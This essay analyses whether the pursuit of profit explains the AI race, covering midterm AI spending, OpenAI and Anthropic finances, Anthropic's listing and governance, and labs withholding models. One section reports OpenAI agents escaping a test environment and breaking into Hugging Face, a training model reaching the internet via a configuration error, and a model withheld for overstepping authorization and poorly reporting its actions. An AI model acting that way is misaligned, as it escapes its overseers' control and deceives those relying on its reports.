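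The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had written a state AI safety law. An Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him. Bores lost 39% to 35%.

In the midterms, the larger of the two networks supported regulation, which complicates the claim that AI companies buy lighter regulation. It also contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Backing regulation can still serve a company that expects to help write the rules. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been offering to Congress, which he considers weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

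Under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. The AI Now Institute's account predicts this kind of arrangement, in which companies under public pressure make promises instead of being bound by laws. But Anthropic was at the same time spending money to elect candidates who wanted AI laws, so the government's own reluctance to regulate may explain the accord as much as the industry's wishes do.

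### Whether governments would race without companies

Lobbying by frontier labs that hoped to hold back Chinese rivals is an unlikely explanation for the first US restrictions on chip exports to China. The government announced them almost two months before ChatGPT came out, when the labs had little revenue to protect, and the restrictions hurt Nvidia.

People from the industry had still influenced the government's thinking. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who also invested in AI companies. Under Trump, Michael Kratsios of Scale AI and the venture investor David Sacks took senior posts in technology policy. When investors advise or work for the government, it is hard to say whether an idea came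 from business or the state.

Governments also have financial motives. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in December 2025, he said the United States would take 25% of the revenue. A government concerned only with military security would have had no reason to allow the sales in exchange for revenue, and Nvidia would have preferred to keep the money.

Europe comes closer to a case of state support without corporate prompting, because it has few frontier labs of its own, yet the European Commission has announced a €20 billion plan for very large AI data centres. European governments may want independence for their own reasons, but the chip supplier Nvidia has also encouraged them by promoting what it calls "sovereign AI", in which each country builds its own systems. The AI Now Institute sees this as a way for Nvidia to depend less on the hyperscalers.

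Race models assume rivalry between states, so better evidence would have to come from records of how officials drafted the 2022 export rules and whom they consulted.

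## Why companies keep racing while losing money

A government can race for security without expecting to earn anything. Companies need backers who expect a return, yet OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. Anyone who says profit drives the race has to explain who keeps funding such losses and why.

### How large the losses are

Anthropic's result for the first half of 2026 ranges from an enormous loss to a comfortable surplus, depending on the measure.

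| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7bn | Everything, including changes in the value of convertible notes |
| Operating loss | about −$0.7bn | Revenue minus the costs of running the business |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6bn | The same, leaving out some costs |
| Operating cash flow | +$3.9bn | Cash received minus cash paid out in running the business |

According to Mowshowitz, about $72 billion of the net loss came from revaluing notes and similar instruments, so Anthropic did not spend that money. The operating loss is calculated from the roughly 4 cents Anthropic lost on each dollar of revenue, and the adjusted figure comes from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Cash flow can be positive despite an operating loss because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash.

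In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI's loss was therefore 19 times Anthropic's, though Pejic put it at 24 times. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because OpenAI's figure is an adjusted loss, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*, and Anthropic's is not. On its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made a profit of about $1.9 billion if its margin was 11%, as Mowshowitz reports, or $2.5 billion if it was 15%, as The Tribune reports. The two companies also calculate revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Even so, OpenAI is clearly losing heavily, and Anthropic is close to breaking even.

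Fast growth can make a company lose money even if all its products pay for themselves. Suppose Larch, the invented billing company, spends $2 million training a model that brings in $5 million the next year, after the cost of running it. If Larch spends $7 million that same year training a successor, it reports a loss of $2 million, although the first model earned two and a half times what it cost to train. Unlike servers, research is usually counted as a cost straight away, so a lab that keeps increasing its research budget will look less profitable than one that has stopped growing.

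The cloud companies, by contrast, make large profits but are running short of cash because they have to pay for servers immediately. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (the operating cash left after capital expenditure) was $62 billion over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

### The $20 billion correction

In late September 2026, a source told reporters that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. Shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, rose 5.3%, Hu and Singh report in *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. Nine days later, Reuters reported annualized revenue of almost $50 billion in *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

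Accounts differ on how the mistaken $68 billion figure arose. A source told Reuters that it came from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which includes sales through cloud companies in its revenue. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) similarly cites someone who said that the figure included gross revenue from partnerships. But Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors added 70% growth to a figure of $40 billion for August, which gives $68 billion. Because the 70% was growth from the start of July, these investors would have counted part of it twice.

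OpenAI's later results support the lower figure of $50 billion. At a run rate of $70 billion, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August, or $2.1 billion a month. That is less than its monthly average in the previous quarter. At $50 billion, July and August come to about $2.9 billion each, which fits a company that was growing throughout.

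### When OpenAI could break even

In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and a loss of $10.1 billion, so its costs were $16.8 billion. In the third quarter, its revenue grew by about 50% and its costs grew by about 24%, to $20.9 billion. The table extrapolates both growth rates.

| | Revenue | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 (reported) | $10.0bn | $20.9bn | −$10.9bn |
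| Fourth quarter of 2026 | $15.0bn | $25.9bn | −$10.9bn |
| First quarter of 2027 | $22.5bn | $32.1bn | −$9.6bn |
| Second quarter of 2027 | $33.8bn | $39.9bn | −$6.1bn |
| Third quarter of 2027 | $50.6bn | $49.4bn | +$1.2bn |

If its costs grew by 24% a quarter, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue fivefold in a year to break even after about four quarters, and it would lose another $27 billion before then. In the second quarter, revenue grew by only 18%, according to ANI. If revenue continued to grow at that rate, with the same growth in costs, OpenAI would never break even, and after four quarters it would be losing $30 billion a quarter.

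OpenAI's forecast is between these cases. It told investors that its run rate would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is 40% growth in a quarter, and at that pace OpenAI would need a little over six quarters.

The result depends just as much on costs, which OpenAI partly controls. If it could hold costs at $20.9 billion, revenue growth of 18% would produce a profit in the fifth quarter. The continuing losses therefore result partly from a decision to keep increasing spending. OpenAI's managers may doubt that revenue would grow even 18% if they stopped increasing it.

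### Paying to win, or to stay in

Companies may accept losses now because they hope to gain a monopoly later. Jin reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share, as a company would if it planned to charge more once its rivals had gone. But a company facing equally good competitors might also have to cut prices, with no prospect of raising them later. An internal plan to raise prices later would be better evidence of a bid for monopoly than the cuts themselves.

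A future monopoly is worth less today when interest rates rise. If it will be worth $1 trillion in ten years, an investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay at most $463 billion for it today, and one who wants 10% would pay at most $386 billion. If investors fund the race because they hope for a monopoly, higher rates should make them less willing to fund it, even when the labs' chances of winning stay the same.

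In Crotty's theory of coerced investment, a firm may spend heavily without expecting any such prize, because it would do worse by holding back. Suppose OpenAI expects to lose $30 billion over the next two years if it trains new models, but $40 billion if it doesn't and its customers leave. Training is then the better choice. If the theory is right, managers in this position will keep spending when interest rates rise or shareholders complain, until they run out of money or their rivals slow down too.

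### Capital with nowhere better to go

Some Marxists attribute the continued investment in AI to overaccumulation in the wider economy, which means that investors have more capital than they can invest profitably. Suppose investors have $100 billion, but ordinary businesses can use only $70 billion of it at a return of 8%, because they could not sell what additional shops and factories produced. The remaining $30 billion can earn 1% in a bank. Investors who could still get 8% would not choose an AI project that offers 3%, but they would put the remaining money into it because 3% is better than 1%.

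The geographer David Harvey argued in *The Limits to Capital* (1982) that surplus capital often goes into buildings and infrastructure, which absorb a lot of money and take years to pay it back. This postpones the problem of surplus capital without solving it. Data centres fit this description well.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke sees the AI investment boom as a response to weak profits elsewhere, not the start of a new period of growth. Labs pay to build expensive models before they can sell anything, while competition and free open models hold prices down. Investors cover the losses through repeated funding rounds. Timcke thinks the obstacles to profit may be permanent.

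Some evidence supports the theory. *The Fetishism of AI*, which Janata Weekly reprinted from the socialist magazine Monthly Review, cites S&P Global economists who attributed 80% of the growth in American private demand in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related technology. We would expect this if investors could find little else worth buying, but AI may also have looked promising enough to draw money away from good investments elsewhere.

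Timcke acknowledges that he had no audited accounts for the leading labs and that his figures don't prove his case. He describes Anthropic as covering negative cash flow with new funding, but its prospectus has since shown that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026 and that it still had most of the money it had raised. His description still fits OpenAI.

If capital were plentiful and short of uses, interest rates should be low. Ten-year American government bonds paid 4.82% in late November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), so investors had a safe alternative to AI. But with inflation at 3.8%, the bonds earned only about 1% in real terms, which a supporter of the theory could reasonably call a poor alternative.

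The theory in its current form fits the cloud companies less well. A company with more capital than it can use doesn't need to sell new shares, but Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion that way and Meta about $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Overaccumulation better describes the earlier years of the boom, when these companies generated more cash each year than they needed for new equipment.

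### Gains for investors without profits for the company

An investor can make money from a company that never earns a profit if someone later pays more for the shares. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic was worth about $20 billion in 2024 and $1.5 trillion when it listed. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever is in a stock index, without judging whether Anthropic will be profitable.

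Marx called shares and bonds "fictitious capital". They are claims on future income, and their price can change while the factories or data centres behind them stay the same. A claim to $5 a year is worth $100 to investors who want a 5% return but only $62.50 to those who want 8%. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding at its listing, so each $1 fall in the share price reduces its market value by about $13 billion without reducing its computing capacity.

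Economists call a market a bubble when people buy mainly because they expect to resell at a higher price. The research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic is worth only $150 billion, Business Today reports. At 25 times earnings, that valuation would require annual profits of $6 billion, while a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require $60 billion. Anthropic's future profits will show which is closer, but nobody can observe them yet, so a high price alone doesn't prove there is a bubble. A bubble also wouldn't prove that the technology is useless. Many internet companies failed in the dot-com crash even though they were right about how important the internet would become.

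*The Fetishism of AI* emphasises the role of credit, which let the largest technology companies immediately build data centres that would have taken many years to pay for out of profits. It calculates that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla invested $561 billion in AI from 2023 to 2025 and earned $35 billion from it. This comparison makes AI look like a worse investment than it is, because servers last about six years and many of these were new, so they had had little time to generate revenue.

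The article adds that the industry expects the American government to rescue it after a crash. Lenders don't seem certain of this. Mowshowitz puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, which it would repay after its other debts, at around 8.5%. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would accept a yield much closer to that of government bonds.

The cloud companies may also be investing in AI to protect businesses that already make money. Such an investment can be worthwhile even if it earns little new revenue, as long as it preserves existing revenue. Google's revenue from search and related services grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first, partly because people read AI summaries instead of clicking on links. Google's summaries hurt its own search business, but without them, users could get their answers from ChatGPT.

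Companies are building to meet demand as well as to defend themselves. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the same year, and Google says it cannot keep up with demand. Managers have also promised growth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company's cloud division could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. He would have to withdraw that forecast if Amazon stopped building.

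### What happened in autumn 2026

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when money becomes more expensive or shareholders lose confidence.

| Why companies accept losses | If interest rates rise | If share prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of monopoly | Backers pay less for a distant prize | Spending continues only if backers still expect a winner |
| Fear of rivals | Spending continues until money runs out | Spending continues despite complaints |
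| Surplus capital | Money moves to safer investments | Money moves to another outlet |
| Gains from selling shares | Share prices fall | New money dries up, even if sales are good |
| Cheap credit | Borrowers cut back, the weakest first | Borrowing becomes harder |
| Defence of an old business | Profitable companies carry on | They carry on while the old business earns money |

CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) reports that AI shares fell in mid-October 2026 on fears that rising interest rates would reduce AI investment. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell from a record of about 31,361 in early October to below 25,000 on November 25. It closed that day at 26,047, 17% below the record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

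Higher interest rates were only one cause of the autumn's falls in share prices. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, connects a sharp fall on November 5 with midterm votes for limits on data centres, and new tariffs added to the fall on November 25. The autumn is therefore a better test of how companies respond to falling share prices than of the effects of higher interest rates.

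Credit seems to have tightened for the weakest borrowers first. Elon Musk said debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. SpaceX, which has other revenue, had just borrowed $40 billion for chips. Musk has a stake in this, since SpaceX also rents out computing power, but his account matches the credit explanation's prediction.

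Large companies could pay for their spending with money other than credit. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lost a combined $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting their results in late October, because investors disliked how much they were spending. LaC News24 reports that Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow that quarter, saw almost no change in its share price. Shareholders were evidently rewarding restraint, yet Amazon, Google and Meta all said they would spend more in 2027. Amazon's Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan."

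This counts somewhat against the idea that shareholders push these companies to race. It is better explained by fear of rivals or defence of an old business. But the companies announced their plans alongside the results that caused the fall, so the plans were not a response to it. Their next spending forecasts, in early 2027, will be better evidence. Strong demand from cloud customers could also justify the spending, even without any rivalry.

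Anthropic's listing counts against the prediction that investors stop providing new money as soon as prices fall. With the market already down, Anthropic and its existing shareholders increased the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), and still sold them above the planned price range. But investors had become more cautious. In early October, some had thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion, but by mid-November they were discussing $1.1–1.3 trillion.

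Six days after trading began, Anthropic's shares fell to just under $75, below the offering price of $83. Anyone who bought at the first trading price of $111.50 had lost about a third of their money. Anthropic kept all the money it had raised, so the fall did not reduce what it could spend on its next models. The fall would matter more to OpenAI, which still has to persuade investors to cover its losses.

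### Whether losses could ever count against the theory

A sceptic could object that capital accumulation can explain any financial outcome. Its proponents can say that profitable labs are racing for profit, that loss-making labs are racing for future profit, and that capitalism is in crisis if investors leave. If the explanation fits profits and losses equally well, neither is evidence for it.

Timcke's article is open to this complaint. He expects a crisis but does not say when it will come or whether it will take the form of gradual mergers, a sudden crash or the conversion of AI into a regulated utility. Almost any future would fit his version of the theory, although it would be refuted if several competing labs earned good profits for many years.

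Supporters of the capital accumulation explanation can reply that accumulation has always depended on expected returns. Marx's cotton spinner put his profit into machinery before he knew whether he would sell the extra yarn. Someone who lends to OpenAI or buys its shares today is likewise paying for what the company might earn later. A loss this year is therefore compatible with the pursuit of profit but isn't evidence of it, and that evidence has to come from what happens when expected returns change.

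The claim that investors fund losses because they expect a profit is circular if the only evidence of that expectation is that they invested. It needs separate evidence, such as managers' forecasts to the board, the interest rates lenders demanded, or the prices at which existing backers tried to sell their stakes. If this evidence showed that a lab's backers had given up hope of a return but kept funding it, capital accumulation would be the wrong explanation for that lab. Its backers would be acting more like donors, or like a state that wanted the technology for its own sake.

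A lab that still has plenty of money is a better test of whether companies race for profit than one whose funding round has failed, because any lab has to slow down when it can't pay for chips, whatever its motives. Anthropic has enough to keep training models for some time even if its prospects get worse. If its expected revenue fell and it cut research while its rivals carried on, its pace would seem to depend on the hope of a return. If it kept spending at the same rate after its managers and shareholders had stopped expecting to get the money back, it would have to be racing for some other reason.

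## Race behaviour that the pursuit of profit does not explain

A company racing only for profit would not turn away customers or stop training unless it expected to profit from doing so. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models they could have sold, and OpenAI twice paused training on its most advanced models. Supporters of the capital accumulation explanation can reply that the companies were protecting later profits, which is more plausible in some of these cases than in others.

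### Models that most customers could not buy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, without releasing the model commercially. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix flaws in important software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It also restricted the later Mythos 5 and 5.1 to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

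Anthropic may have given up little revenue by withholding Mythos from the public. It charged partners $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of its best public model at the time. It also offered up to $100 million of free use, about 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Computing power was scarce, so chips that weren't running Mythos could earn revenue from older models. If an hour on a chip earned $10 from an older model and would have earned $12 from Mythos, withholding Mythos cost Anthropic $2 for that hour.

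OpenAI did sell GPT-6 Astra in September, but gave only a small group of testers full use of its hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping attackers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which could drive customers away. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Profit explains this restriction fairly well, because criminals are not valuable customers and vetted companies may pay extra for a tool that others cannot get.

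The American government forced some delays, so those delays are not evidence of what the companies wanted. According to another Fortune article (2026), export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped some of its work after each incident and also cancelled a release.

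| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | It resumed under stricter security |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | It started the run again |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | It resumed without internet access |
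| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

The pauses were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. The company gave no total, but its costs averaged about $227 million a day in the third quarter, or $2.5 billion over 11 days. Much of that paid for serving customers, which continued, so the idle resources cost less than $2.5 billion. Delays to future products would add to the cost.

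Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the index, ahead of Gemini's 60 but behind Fable's 65.

The pauses are also hard to explain with the coordination account, because OpenAI slowed down without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. A short pause may not set a company back enough to lose it the race. OpenAI also stayed in the race. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model to earn a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development.

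### When caution pays

Liability is the best profit-based explanation for OpenAI's pause in training. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and another break-in would cost the company $20 billion in damages and lost customers. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 5 percentage points. OpenAI had reason to worry, since it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

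Liability cannot explain every precaution, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. It has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would do a hundred times that much harm than one that would just bankrupt it. The incidents of 2026 were far smaller, so liability could explain OpenAI's response to them even if its managers had no concern for humanity, though they may have been concerned.

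Capital accumulation explains the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra even more easily. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A business would not want an accounting agent that went beyond its instructions, so a careful company might withhold such a model as defective. OpenAI also had a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, to sell in the meantime.

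A company's concern for its reputation before a stock listing is a weaker explanation. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argues in The National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* that an accident, for example in air traffic control, could make Anthropic's shares nearly worthless. If so, shareholders have a reason to want safe models. Baker, however, concludes that Anthropic was hurrying to sell its shares before an accident happened. A share sale would have to explain both why Anthropic released Opus 5.5 shortly before its listing and why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while raising money, and it explains neither very well without a prediction made beforehand.

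Large labs might also accept expensive safeguards in the hope that governments will impose them on everyone. OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search its training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A small competitor would struggle to pay for a similar search, which gives OpenAI a reason to support a rule requiring one. But OpenAI had to fix its own systems whether or not such a rule existed.

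### Employees who asked for a way to slow down

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

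Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work, and Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Race models predict such support, because a lab that would lose by slowing down alone can still want a rule that slows everyone.

Theories based on capital can also predict it. In *Capital*, Marx cites an 1863 petition in which 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked Parliament to restrict child labour. The firms deplored the practice but said no agreement among manufacturers could stop it. In the invented steel industry from the section on Marx, both firms would likewise sign a binding promise not to build, because each would earn 10 instead of 5. The letter is therefore good evidence that labs feel trapped by competition, but it doesn't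 show whether they are competing for profit or something else.

The accounts differ more in what they imply a lab would give up. If profit is the main motive, companies should prefer limits that protect their sales. If they mainly fear what a rival's AI could do, they should also accept limits that reduce their revenue, provided that everyone else does. The letter is consistent with either motive, because it calls only for the means to slow down later, and signing it didn't commit any company to train or sell less.

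The employees' support is harder to explain by profit. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a count by Andrew Trask in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's employees signed at the highest rate even though they were probably about to make a great deal of money from the listing. Several signatories wrote about losing control of AI rather than about Anthropic's position, which slower progress might protect. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI can rapidly build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

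However, over 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign, and Trask's headcounts come from LinkedIn. Anthropic's staff may also have signed at a higher rate because their chief executive signed, or because of the kind of people who choose to work there. The letter shows that many people inside the labs fear the race, but it does not show that they can stop it.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's owners have less control over the company than owners usually do. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Founder LLC holds that share for seven of Anthropic's founders. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

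The founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, according to figures in Financial Express. That is roughly 13% of the shares outstanding. Their control therefore comes mostly from the special share.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no Anthropic shares, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg. The trustees are supposed to keep the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace directors who refuse to dismiss him.

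The Trust's independence has limits. In June 2026, before the founders' special share was public, Fortune (2026) reported a paper's finding that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will at that stage serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

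Public shareholders therefore cannot order Anthropic to speed up. They could pay less for its shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests some might, because the company has to consider public benefit as well as profit. But the effect would be small. To raise $20 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would sell 241 million shares. At a 10% discount it would sell another 27 million, about 0.2% of the company, and the founders would keep their 50.1%.

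Investors matter more to a company that is running out of money. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor, as saying that the real constraint on any concern for society would be that "Anthropic needs money". Anthropic had about $237 billion after its share sales, so for now it depends more on customers than on new investors, and Founder LLC cannot control whether those customers buy a rival's model.

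Marx would have expected this. A company still has to compete no matter who votes its shares, so the founders have to keep their products good enough to sell. They still have some choice, though. Ending sales to Chinese-owned companies cost Anthropic perhaps a few per cent of its revenue, and the company survived easily. A decision that cost half its revenue would be a much harder test of that freedom.

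Founder control can also help a company race. Weinberg reports that Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, and Meta has spent enormous sums on AI. Pressure from shareholders is a poor explanation for this spending, because they could not have forced him to do it. Either he thought the market required it or he wanted to build AI for other reasons.

### Similar backers, different choices

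OpenAI and Anthropic share some investors, including Microsoft and the investment firms Fidelity and Altimeter. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic gets $13Bn in latest round, valuation triples to $183Bn* (2025) lists both firms among Anthropic's funders. Despite the shared investors, OpenAI built a consumer business and now carries ads, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and has promised to keep ads out of Claude.

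Investors may have wanted the two companies to differ, because those who own shares in both gain little when the companies chase the same customers. Once each company has its own customers, revenue explains many of its later choices, including those about advertising. It explains less well how the companies came to have different customers. Luck played a part, since OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to attract so many people.

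The companies also differ on openness. OpenAI published the parameters of two models in August 2025, when Anthropic had published none. In July 2026, Anthropic was "notably absent" from the signatories of a letter in favour of openness, according to Willison. Amodei warned that criminals could misuse open-weight models, but said he had never wanted to ban them.

Anthropic has a commercial reason not to release its models' weights, because customers can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Meta loses less by giving models away, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. But OpenAI also sells models and has released some with open weights, so selling models cannot fully explain why Anthropic has not. OpenAI may have lost little because it kept its best models closed. Anthropic could have done the same, and its managers' fear of misuse is a plausible reason why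 it did not.

### Money and talent before revenue

People were trying to build AGI long before they could sell it. OpenAI's first donors expected no financial return, so profit does not explain their gifts.

Company spending is less clear evidence. In 2014, the Chinese search company Baidu gave the researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to research and use AI, according to Big Technology. Baidu had no AGI to sell, but better AI could improve its existing products. A company can invest for profit even if the researchers it funds have other aims.

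Amodei joined Ng's team that November. He had studied biology after his father died of an illness that became far more curable within four years, and he came to think that AI could handle biological problems too complex for people. He told this story in 2025, when he was running a company that sold AI, so he had reason to present his motives favourably. But a former partner gave a similar account of how the death affected him, and he did his biology research years before he could have expected to get rich from chatbots.

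Amodei's career also supports the explanation from capital accumulation. He left academia because companies could pay for the work, and the donations OpenAI received were far too small for the models it wanted to train. Convictions can explain why people started, but they needed capital to buy thousands of chips.

### Gaps in principle and gaps in the evidence

Capital accumulation cannot explain, even in principle, why people pursue a goal without expecting a financial return, or why they take precautions that cost more than they are expected to save or earn. Possible causes of such behaviour include a conviction that AGI will save or destroy the world, and the status that researchers gain by being first. State-run or nonprofit developers could race for these reasons even without investors.

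Better evidence may close other gaps in the explanation. OpenAI's internal estimates could show whether it expected its pauses to save more than they cost. Anthropic's records could show how much demand it turned away by restricting Mythos. Researchers could also compare companies with the same investors and ask who chose each company's customers, and why. If managers repeatedly accepted large losses that they never expected to recover, the pursuit of profit would not explain those choices, even if it explained the rest of the business well.

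The Long-Term Benefit Trust has not yet faced a public test under the new ownership structure. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19, and no public document shows the trustees overruling the company's managers on a release. The clearest test would be a model that customers wanted and Anthropic could legally sell, but that the trustees considered too dangerous.
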